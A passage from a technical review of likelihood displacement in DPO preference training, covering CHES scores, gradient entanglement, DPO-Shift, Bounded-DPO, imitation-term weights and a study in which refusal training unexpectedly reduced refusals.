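The log-ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen from 2.9 to 4.9, so the preference loss has fallen, and the model now usually answers "Yes". The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one in Razin and colleagues' theorem. Under the theorem, the preferred token's probability falls faster when the unembeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens have a larger inner product, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens align more with the difference between those two. The theorem simplifies the network by assuming that training can move each hidden embedding freely.

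Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, reached the opposite conclusion about single tokens. They proved that DPO raises the probability of the preferred token and lowers that of the rejected one, and observed this when training the small model GPT-2 to label tweets "Positive" or "Negative". In their proof, the hidden embeddings are frozen and only the last layer is trained, which rules out the movement that causes the problem in the example above. This explains why the theorems differ. The experiments also differ in model, task and word pairs, and neither group tested which of these differences matters.

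### Which pairs cause displacement?

For responses of many tokens, the hidden embeddings matter as well as the unembeddings. Razin and colleagues condensed their analysis into one number per pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

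$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product and $\lVert H_w \rVert^2$ is the inner product of $H_w$ with itself. A high score means that, as this particular model represents them, the two responses are alike. Computing it takes one pass over the dataset and no training.

Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and took five subsets of 512 pairs each, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They trained a model with DPO on each subset separately, repeating each run three times. The choice of pairs determined whether the preferred responses gained or lost log-probability. Preferred responses gained log-probability on the lowest-scoring subsets, and the higher a subset's score, the more they lost. The pattern held for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, and Razin and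 colleagues report similar findings on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

Two simpler measures of similarity failed the same test. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which the developers of DPOP had proposed as the cause. The other was the inner product of the two final hidden embeddings. When the pairs were ranked by either measure, the preferred responses became more likely in nearly all subsets, so neither measure identified the harmful pairs.

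CHES depends heavily on response length because current models tend to produce hidden embeddings that point in broadly the same direction. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products were positive. In the extreme case where every hidden embedding is the same unit vector, a 10-token preferred response and a 20-token rejected one would score 10 × 20 − 10² = 100, while swapping the labels would give 20 × 10 − 20² = −200. High-scoring pairs in UltraFeedback often have a longer rejected response. To avoid selecting for length, Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version when they filtered data.

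Public preference datasets contain many pairs in which the two responses are nearly identical. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) quote an UltraFeedback pair in which both responses say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the preferred one adds only that Dan is the protagonist. UltraFeedback's creators had several models answer each prompt and then had GPT-4 rate the answers. When the question is simple, the models often give much the same answer.

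### How preference training removed refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for harm in a realistic setting. They took two small chat models that already refused many unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was preferred. Otherwise, a separate reward model chose the preferred response. They trained on 85% of the pairs and used the rest as a test set.

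Training meant only to increase refusals reduced them instead. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The falls on the test prompts were similar.

Both models initially refused most requests, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals. The models were learning to prefer one refusal to another, much as the earlier ones had learned to prefer "No" to "Never", and probability moved from refusals to compliance. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, refusals fell about as far as they had on the full dataset.

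They compared three ways of preventing the fall:

- **Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss.** Refusal rates no longer dropped.
- **Filtering the pairs.** They kept only the 5% with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores and trained with plain DPO. Refusal rates rose by more than they did with the SFT term. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again.
- **Replacing the responses.** SORRY-Bench supplies responses from a range of other models, with labels from human raters. Plain DPO on these caused no displacement and no loss of refusals.

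The pairs that caused the damage were on-task and on-policy, since they concerned the right requests and the model had written both responses. Fresh samples from the model therefore do not protect against this damage when nearly all of them are alike. The off-policy responses from SORRY-Bench worked better, probably because they offered a clear contrast. The filtering result supports selecting data rather than changing the loss, but it comes from two small models and one narrow goal. Razin and colleagues did not try to preserve helpfulness, so a model that refused every request would have looked like a complete success.

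### When is a falling probability harmless?

Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's successful use in general instruction following that displacement there is often benign. Yang and colleagues' measurements support this. After plain DPO on UltraFeedback, Llama 3-8B assigned a lower average log-probability to the preferred responses in the test set, but its score on MT-Bench, where a stronger model grades answers to a set of questions, rose from 5.64 to 6.51.

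An open-ended question has many acceptable answers. The preferred response in a typical chat pair is only the better of two samples, so a policy can shift from it to equally good answers without getting worse. Yuan and colleagues point out that when a model still in training wrote both responses, it is unclear how their probabilities should change.

The fall in the preferred response's probability matters more when the model is meant to learn to produce that response. Yuan and colleagues give the examples of a small model learning from a stronger model's answers and of mathematics or coding data with preferred solutions written by humans. The fall also matters when the two responses are nearly alike and the unrated alternatives include something dangerous, as with refusals. A developer can check for displacement by logging the probability of the preferred responses during training, but this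 does not show which responses became more likely instead. To find out, the developer has to sample from the trained model and read or grade what it writes.

### How training on one response moves the other

Yuan and colleagues explain the joint movement with gradients. The gradient of a response's log-probability is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise that log-probability fastest. Call the two gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, and to a first approximation the log-probabilities change by

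$$\Delta u_w \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta u_l \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, on $\beta$ and on how well the policy already fits the pair. The inner product appears in both formulas, so neither response moves independently of the other. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second change from the first gives $C\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so a small step always widens the margin or leaves it alone. With $C = 1$, three choices of numbers show the possible outcomes:

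| $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | rises by 1 | falls by 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | falls by 1 | falls by 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | rises by 4 | rises by 1 |

The middle row shows likelihood displacement. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which is why both probabilities usually fall. The last row is dangerous when the rejected response is something the model must never write, because a wider margin is no evidence that the model has become less likely to write it.

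The inner product is large when two responses contain the same tokens in similar contexts. Yuan and colleagues analysed pairs that differ in a single token, assuming that the tokens after it are at least as probable following the preferred token as following the rejected one. Under this assumption, the differing token's probability changes as intended, the probabilities of earlier tokens do not change, and the identical later tokens become less likely in the preferred response. To test this, they lengthened the tweet labels. The preferred response lost probability when the labels were "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", and lost more when both labels ended with "based on my judgement".

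This seems to contradict the finding that edit distance does not predict displacement, but the two results probably concern different data. In the tweet labels, the responses in a pair share nearly all their text, and the suffix is identical in every pair. Most UltraFeedback pairs are separately written answers, for which edit distance is a poor indicator of how the model represents them.

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on human comparisons of Reddit summaries using several objectives. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses tended to fall. The preferred response's log-probability rose consistently under CPO, DPOP and SLiC-HF, each of which has a term that supports that response. Under SPPO, the preferred response's log-probability rose and the rejected one's fell. SPPO therefore trained differently from DPO, although Gaikwad groups it with the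 methods that are algebraically equivalent to DPO.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, follow the effect of each training step on everything else the model might say. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses their framework to study needless refusals, writes the effect of a step taken on prompt $x$ on the predictions for another prompt $x'$ as

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x')\; \mathcal{K}(x', x)\; \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

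From right to left, $\mathcal{G}$ is the change in the training example's logits that would reduce the loss. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly the network links the two prompts, and so how much of that change carries over. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, and $\eta$ is the step size. The formula applies directly to predicting one token.

Ren and Sutherland use this kind of analysis to explain what they call the squeezing effect, in which running DPO on off-policy pairs for too long makes even the desired responses less likely. To see how the softmax function causes this, suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. Lowering its log-probability by gradient descent reduces its own logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. After one step of size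 1, the probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token has gained probability, while the two middle tokens have lost it even though the data did not penalise them. If one of those middle tokens was the start of a good answer, that answer is now less likely.

Where the two responses share the same preceding text, DPO's push on the preferred token cancels this side effect, but the cancellation is no longer exact after the responses diverge. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes probability concentrating on outputs the model was already confident in, while responses that were already unlikely lose the most. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, traces squeezing to easy negatives, which are rejected responses the model would hardly ever produce. The loss on such pairs is small, but the push against the rejected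 response remains large and noisy.

Off-policy pairs are likely to contain easy negatives, because another model's bad answer may be one the policy would never write. On-policy pairs avoid that problem, but the two responses in a pair can be too similar, as the refusal experiment showed. Switching between the two sources may therefore replace one cause of displacement with another.

### Changing the margin itself

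The push against the rejected response causes much of the trouble, so an obvious remedy is to weaken it. Removing it altogether might do harm, because *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that it may be part of the reason DPO generalises better than SFT. Two methods from 2025 keep the push but limit it.

**DPO-Shift.** Yang and colleagues multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a number $f$ slightly below one:

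$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[(u_w - v_w) - f\,(u_l - v_l)]\big)$$

If both log-ratios fall by 10, the bracketed term in DPO's loss does not change. With $f = 0.95$ the term shrinks by 0.5, so the loss penalises the joint fall. With $f = 1.05$ it grows by 0.5, so the loss rewards it. Yang and colleagues tried 1.05 on Llama 3-8B, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

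Compared with one step of DPO, one step of DPO-Shift provably changes the preferred response's log-probability by an extra amount proportional to $1 - f$ and to the inner product of the two gradients. On the UltraFeedback test set, that inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so the preferred response usually ends up more probable than under DPO, though the margin is narrower.

DPO-Shift made the preferred responses much more probable than DPO did. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and its inverse is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. On the preferred responses of the test set, perplexity was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift with $f = 0.95$, so the average token probabilities were 0.05 and 0.22. The effect on quality was much smaller, as the table of MT-Bench scores shows, with GPT-4o as the judge.

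| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, some with a fixed $f$ and some with an $f$ that changed during training. Seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen, but picking the best of 16 after seeing the results overstates the method's benefit. At $f = 0.95$, the setting that made the preferred responses much more predictable, neither model scored higher than with DPO. DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons, winning consistently when $f$ was close to one. However, the judge in those comparisons saw a reference answer and was told to reward closeness to it, which favours any method that keeps the preferred responses likely.

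DPO-Shift does not solve the three-response problem either. For any positive $f$, the bracket still grows without limit as b's probability goes to zero, so the policy that gives half its probability to c remains a minimiser.

**Bounded-DPO.** Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, set out to remove that solution. In the margin they replace the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's:

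$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda_{\mathrm{mix}}\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1 - \lambda_{\mathrm{mix}})\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The mixture probability of the rejected response cannot fall below $(1 - \lambda_{\mathrm{mix}})\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, however unlikely the policy makes that response. Near this floor, the loss can improve further only if the preferred response becomes more likely. In the three-response example, with $\lambda_{\mathrm{mix}} = 0.5$, the mixture probability of b stops at 0.225, and the loss then keeps falling until a has all the probability.

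The same floor limits how much probability the preferred response can lose. If training starts at the reference model and every step lowers the loss, the ratio of $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to the mixture never drops below its starting value. The preferred response therefore keeps at least a fraction $1 - \lambda_{\mathrm{mix}}$ of its original probability, which is half at the recommended setting. Cho and colleagues prove this for a dataset of one pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some of them rises, so the guarantee does not extend to each pair.

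For the last section's pair, with log-ratios of −2 and −8 and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO-Shift at $f = 0.95$ gives a loss of 0.45, almost the same as DPO's 0.44. Bounded-DPO gives a loss of 0.76, higher than the 0.69 at the start of training, so it penalises the change.

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with each objective. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. All scores are percentages.

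| Objective | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO plus NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO comes first in every column, but Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. IFEval has 541 prompts, so chance alone could shift a score by about two points, and Bounded-DPO leads DPO by less than that for both models. The results are consistent with a modest benefit but do not establish one. The effect on response probabilities is clearer. When Cho and colleagues trained the 0.5B model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses, while Bounded-DPO raised the preferred response's probability, lowered the rejected one's and stayed close to the reference model.

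Three papers from 2026 propose new remedies for displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* attributes displacement to the lack of normalisation of DPO's implicit reward across responses, and adds a term that conserves the total probability of each pair. If that total were conserved exactly in the three-response example, a and b would keep their combined probability of 0.9, and c could not rise above 0.1. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other measures of distance. *ACPO* addresses displacement in models that work with images and text.

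*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue, but its example of the harm is the 2024 refusal experiment on Gemma-2B. The measurements in this section also come from models released in 2024 or earlier, with at most 8 billion parameters. They show that training with a margin loss can remove behaviour a model already had, but not how often this happens when developers train today's much larger models.

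## What does the imitation term add, and how much is enough?

DPO-Shift and Bounded-DPO limit the push against the rejected response, whereas an imitation term keeps that push and adds another towards the preferred response. As the margin between the two responses grows during training, DPO's own push weakens but the imitation term's does not, so the imitation term gains relative influence.

### The gradient of the combined loss

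For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m) - \lambda\, u_w, \qquad m = \beta\,[(u_w - v_w) - (u_l - v_l)]$$

The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin $m$ rises by $\beta$ for each unit of $u_w$ and falls by $\beta$ for each unit of $u_l$, while the reference model's terms are constants. Gradient descent therefore pushes the two log-probabilities with these strengths:

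$$\text{preferred, upwards: } \beta\,\sigma(-m) + \lambda \qquad\qquad \text{rejected, downwards: } \beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability of the wrong ranking under the policy's implied rewards. It starts at one half and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.003$, with the imitation term summed over the response.

| Margin $m$ | Push from the margin loss | Total push on the preferred response | Imitation term's share |
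|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 20% |
| 3.5 | 0.003 | 0.006 | about half |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.0037 | 82% |

The comparison between the two responses dominates training on a pair at a margin of 0.6, but at a margin of 5 the training is nearly plain imitation. Since $\beta$ is 0.1, a margin of 5 requires a gap of 50 between the two log-ratios, so a pair reaches it only after the policy has moved far from the reference model on at least one response. Within a batch, the policy may still be learning the comparison from a hard pair while it mostly copies the preferred response of an easy one.

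Liu and colleagues use this gradient to explain why tuning $\beta$ cannot replace the imitation term. For a single pair, DPO always moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, the difference between the two responses' gradients, and $\beta$ only changes the size of the step. The imitation term changes the direction by adding more of $g_w$. The argument is exact for one pair, but over a batch $\beta$ also changes how much each pair counts relative to the others, which can change the direction of the combined step.

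The extra push does not guarantee that the preferred response gains probability, because the two responses still move each other. Write $a$ for $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. To a first approximation, one step changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\Delta u_w \propto (a + \lambda)\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - a\,\langle g_w, g_l\rangle, \qquad \Delta u_l \propto (a + \lambda)\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - a\,\lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

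In one of the last section's examples, with $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 = 4$, $\lVert g_l\rVert^2 = 9$ and $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle = 5$, the preferred response lost probability under plain DPO. If we add the imitation term with $\lambda = 0.003$ and hold these gradients fixed, the preferred response still loses probability until the margin passes 2, and then gains. Beyond a margin of about 3.2, the rejected response gains too, because imitating one response also raises the probability of a similar one. Beyond about 4.6, the rejected response gains faster than the preferred one, so the margin narrows.

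Real gradients change during training, so these thresholds are only illustrative. They do show two effects that are hard to see from the loss formula. With a small imitation weight, the probability of the preferred response may fall early in training and recover only later. A step on the combined loss can also narrow the margin, which a small DPO step on a single pair never does.

### What does imitation reward?

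The imitation term minimises the forward KL divergence from the preferred data to the policy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{chosen}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ is the distribution from which the preferred responses came. It forces the policy to cover everything in the data, but only slightly penalises it for putting some probability on responses that the data lack. The reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{chosen}})$, averages over the policy's own responses, so it penalises the policy for producing what the data lack but lets it ignore much of what they contain. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls the first behaviour mass-covering and the second mode-seeking.

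*Example: half of the preferred answers to a mathematics problem are full derivations and half are short solutions. A garbled mixture of the two styles almost never appears.*

Suppose the data give the three kinds of answer probabilities of 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001, and the developer can choose between only two policies.

| Policy | Derivation | Short solution | Garbled mixture | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
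|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both styles | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Settles on one style | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 1.30 | 0.60 |

The forward divergence favours the first policy, even though one in five of its answers is garbled. The reverse divergence favours the second, which nearly always gives a good answer but almost never uses the short style. If the policy could match the data exactly, both divergences would be zero and the choice between them would not matter. Xiao and colleagues make the same point about SFT and RLHF, which in theory share an optimum but need full data coverage and unlimited computation to reach it.

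They also derive the Bradley-Terry loss from imitation, which helps to explain why the two parts of the combined loss behave so differently. Start with a policy equal to the reference model reweighted by $e^{r}$, as in the derivation of DPO with $\beta = 1$. Up to a constant, the NLL of a preferred response under that policy is

$$-r_w + \log \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)}$$

The sum runs over every possible response. Xiao and colleagues replace the reference model with a distribution that gives the preferred and rejected responses a probability of one half each. The sum shrinks to two terms, and apart from another constant the expression becomes

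$$-r_w + \log\big(e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}\big) = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

This is the loss for fitting a reward model to pairs. Xiao and colleagues conclude that reward learning in RLHF is a form of imitation, and that the reinforcement learning stage then copies the result into the policy by minimising a reverse KL divergence. The conclusion depends on a drastic substitution, since no real reference model produces only the two responses in the pair. But the substitution makes it clear that the margin loss compares the preferred response with only one alternative, while the imitation loss compares it with every response the model could give. That is why, in Liu and colleagues' three-response example, the imitation term ruled out the policy that gave half its probability to the unrated response c.

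The imitation term also has the same weight $\lambda$ whether the preferred response is excellent or poor. If a labeller chose the better of two poor answers, the term pushes the policy towards a poor answer. The margin loss carries less of this risk, because it only pushes the policy to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. An imitation term should therefore help most when somebody has checked that the preferred responses are good, and least when the policy can already write better ones.

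### A large gain on school mathematics

In the clearest test of the term, from 2024, Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat with and without the NLL term on the same first-round pairs of correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions, built as described earlier. They also varied the starting point, since an SFT stage before DPO might have had the same effect as the term.

| Training on the first-round pairs | Starting model | GSM8K accuracy |
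|---|---|---|
| none | chat model | 55.6% |
| DPO | chat model | 61.8% |
| DPO | chat model after SFT on the preferred solutions | 60.3% |
| DPO plus NLL | chat model | 73.1% |
| DPO plus NLL | chat model after SFT on the preferred solutions | 73.1% |

The imitation term added 11.3 percentage points to accuracy on GSM8K when training started from the ordinary model. The test set has 1,319 problems, so the sampling error in this difference is about two points, too small to explain the gain. Doubling the number of preference pairs raised accuracy far less, from 73.1% to 74.8%. A second round of training on fresh pairs brought it to 78.0%.

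Running SFT before DPO did not replace the NLL term. During plain DPO, the log-probability of the preferred solutions fell, and it fell further when the model had first been trained to imitate them. With the NLL term, it rose from either starting point. This fits the gradient, because an earlier SFT stage raises the preferred response's probability but nothing in the DPO loss then keeps it high. The margin kept growing in all four runs, so a developer could not have used it alone to tell the better runs from the worse ones.

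The imitation term's weight was modest, adding only about a tenth to DPO's initial push. The term may have mattered so much because a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model share a lot of text, so their gradients largely cancel in the DPO step, while nothing cancels the imitation term's gradient. Pang and colleagues did not measure the gradients, so this is a conjecture.

The preferred set also suited imitation because every sampled solution in it had reached the known answer. Pang and colleagues added the dataset's human-written solutions, since the model had failed to solve some problems at all. They did not check the reasoning, so the term also trained the model to copy solutions that reached the right answer by faulty steps.

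### Small gains in chat

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two chat models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts, and a fine-tuned Gemma 7B on a 7,000-pair mixture of public preference datasets. The DPO and RPO runs used the same settings, except that RPO added the imitation term with $\eta = 0.005$. AlpacaEval 2.0 reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

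| Model | Training | MT-Bench | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | SFT only | 5.09 | 7.19% | 4.69% |
| Mistral | DPO | 7.28 | 21.15% | 17.27% |
| Mistral | RPO | 7.38 | 23.28% | 21.01% |
| Gemma | SFT only | 7.27 | 8.35% | 4.61% |
| Gemma | DPO | 7.69 | 15.36% | 13.69% |
| Gemma | RPO | 7.92 | 15.51% | 13.85% |

RPO outperformed DPO in every comparison, and in both set-ups it kept the log-probability of preferred responses notably higher during training. Its quality gains over DPO were small compared with the gain from preference training itself. For Mistral, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 14 points over SFT, and the imitation term added another 2. For Gemma, the imitation term added 0.15 points.

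AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a difference of two points could be chance. The released Zephyr model scored 13.20%, nearly eight points below the DPO model that Liu and colleagues trained with a similar recipe. Details of the training run can evidently matter more than the imitation term does at this weight.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare answers to held-out prompts from each training dataset. RPO beat DPO 56% to 44% with Mistral and 54% to 46% with Gemma. Each comparison used 150 prompts, so even the larger lead is only about one and a half standard errors from a tie.

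The imitation term added less with the smaller dataset, but the comparison does not show that the term needs many pairs, because the base model, the mixture of prompts and the number of passes over the data also differed.

A separate experiment on Gemma averaged the imitation term over tokens, with a coefficient of 0.2. On GSM8K, without written-out reasoning, RPO scored 49.9%, against 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% for the starting model. On ARC, a set of science questions, RPO beat DPO by 3.4 points on the easier part but trailed by 0.2 on the harder part. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the two tied at 54.2%, and RPO led by 2.4 points on a stricter version. The GSM8K gain is the most convincing, but it is less than half the gain Pang and colleagues measured, possibly in part because the preferred responses came from a general mixture rather than from checked solutions to similar problems.

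### Five weights and a rival method

Most recipes give one weight and little information about the others. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried SFT-term weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 when training a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. A weight of 0.03 gave the best performance on AlpacaEval 2.0.

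The sweep was a baseline for the paper's own method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), which changes how DPO uses the reference model. Even a strong reference model gives the rejected response the higher log-probability on about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, which are called "pessimistic" pairs. On these pairs, DPO's gradient can shrink before the policy ranks the two responses correctly.

*Example: the reference model puts the preferred response 3 units of log-probability behind the rejected one, and the policy has cut the deficit to 1.*

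The policy still favours the wrong response, but it has improved on the reference model by 2. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's push has already dropped to 12% of its maximum. HyPO treats a pessimistic reference model as neutral:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[(u_w - u_l) - \max(0,\, v_w - v_l)]\big)$$

In the example, HyPO's margin becomes −1, and the push is 73% of its maximum. When the reference model already favours the preferred response, HyPO and DPO are the same. The effect in the example depends on $\beta$. The controlled comparison of DPO and HyPO used $\beta = 0.01$. At that value, an improvement of 2 would hardly reduce DPO's push, and only gaps of a hundred units or more would reduce it much.

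An imitation term also continues to train the policy on pessimistic pairs after DPO's gradient has become small, but it does the same on every other pair and ignores the rejected response. In the table, the agreement rate is the share of held-out pairs for which the policy gives the preferred response the higher log-probability.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Agreement rate |
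|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO plus SFT, weight 0.03 | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The imitation term raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.8 points but did not change the raw one, which suggests that the model's answers became a little shorter but no more persuasive to the judge. The 1.8 points are probably an overestimate, because Yuan, Yu and colleagues chose the weight on the same benchmark. They give no scores for the other four weights, so readers cannot tell how sharply performance changes around 0.03, or whether a weight of 0.5 was worse than no term at all.

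HyPO beat DPO plus SFT by 2.7 points on the length-controlled rate, 6.6 on the raw rate and 4.1 on agreement. The DPO plus SFT baseline used a weight tuned on the benchmark, so the comparison does not seem to favour HyPO. These results are for the basic form of HyPO. Yuan, Yu and colleagues reached 34.7% on the length-controlled rate by also using a stronger reference model and requiring a larger margin, neither of which was part of the DPO plus SFT run.

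The agreement rate needs some caution because it compares total log-probabilities, which puts longer preferred responses at a disadvantage. HyPO and imitation are also both vulnerable to wrong labels. When the reference model correctly disagrees with a label, HyPO trains harder on the error than DPO would, and an imitation term trains the model to copy the mislabelled response.

### Putting the weights on one scale

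The best weight was 1 for Pang and colleagues and 0.03 for Yuan, Yu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used 0.005 in chat. We can compare these weights only if we know whether each NLL is summed or averaged over tokens, because averaging divides the NLL by the response's length. The worked example's weight of 0.003 on a summed NLL is equivalent to a weight on an averaged NLL of 0.06 for a 20-token response, 0.6 for 200 tokens and 6 for 2,000.

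The two conventions also weight tokens differently within one dataset. Summing gives every token the same weight, so long responses contribute most of the gradient, whereas averaging gives every response the same weight, so a token in a short response counts for more than one in a long response. Because DPO's margin normally uses sums, an averaged imitation term becomes weaker relative to the DPO term when a developer moves a recipe from short answers to long chains of reasoning, even if its coefficient stays the same.

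The published formula does not always show whether a group summed or averaged the NLL over tokens. Yuan, Yu and colleagues write the SFT term as a plain log-probability, which implies a sum, but they report that at a weight of 0.5 the term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the unweighted NLL must have been about 1.4. If that were the sum over a 200-token response, the average token probability would be above 0.99, which is implausible for a chat answer. If it were the average per token, a typical token probability would be about 0.25, so they almost certainly averaged.

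$\beta$ also matters, so the table gives the ratio of the imitation term's push to DPO's at the start of training, again for a 200-token preferred response. It also includes the recipe from *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which trains Qwen3.5-4B with length-normalised DPO plus an imitation term. The ratio for that recipe is calculated assuming that both terms average over tokens.

| Recipe | Stated weight | $\beta$ | Convention | Imitation push relative to DPO's |
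|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, mathematics | 1 | 0.1 | averaged | 10% |
| Liu and colleagues, chat | 0.005, multiplied by $\beta$ | any | summed | 1% |
| Yuan, Yu and colleagues, best weight | 0.03 | 0.01 | averaged | 3% |
| Yuan, Yu and colleagues, largest weight | 0.5 | 0.01 | averaged | 50% |
| *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* | 0.5 | 0.5 | averaged in both parts | 200% |

The weights stated by Pang and colleagues and by Yuan, Yu and colleagues differ by a factor of 33, but the strength of their imitation terms relative to the comparison term differs by a factor of about three. If the DPO plus SFT run used a $\beta$ of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the third and fourth entries would be ten times smaller. The last recipe has the same stated weight as the top of the 2026 sweep, but its imitation term is four times as strong relative to the comparison term.

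Yuan, Yu and colleagues stopped their sweep at 0.5 to keep the SFT loss no larger than the DPO loss. But training follows gradients, so the size of a loss is a poor guide to its influence. At 0.5, the imitation gradient was still only half the size of DPO's, by the table's estimate.

The gradient also suggests what "enough" would mean. The preferred response gains probability in a step on its own pair if

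$$\lambda > \beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(\frac{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}{\lVert g_w\rVert^2} - 1\right)$$

If the ratio in the brackets is below one, the preferred response gains probability without the imitation term. At the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, a ratio of 1.1 requires $\lambda$ above 0.005. For a 200-token response, that equals a weight of 1 on the imitation loss averaged over tokens, which is the weight Pang and colleagues used. A ratio of 2 requires $\lambda$ above 0.05, or an averaged weight above 10. No single weight is enough for every dataset, because the ratio depends on how similarly the model treats the two responses. The condition also leaves out the effect of other pairs in the batch. A developer can do a short trial run and raise the weight if the preferred responses lose probability.

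### Can the term do harm?

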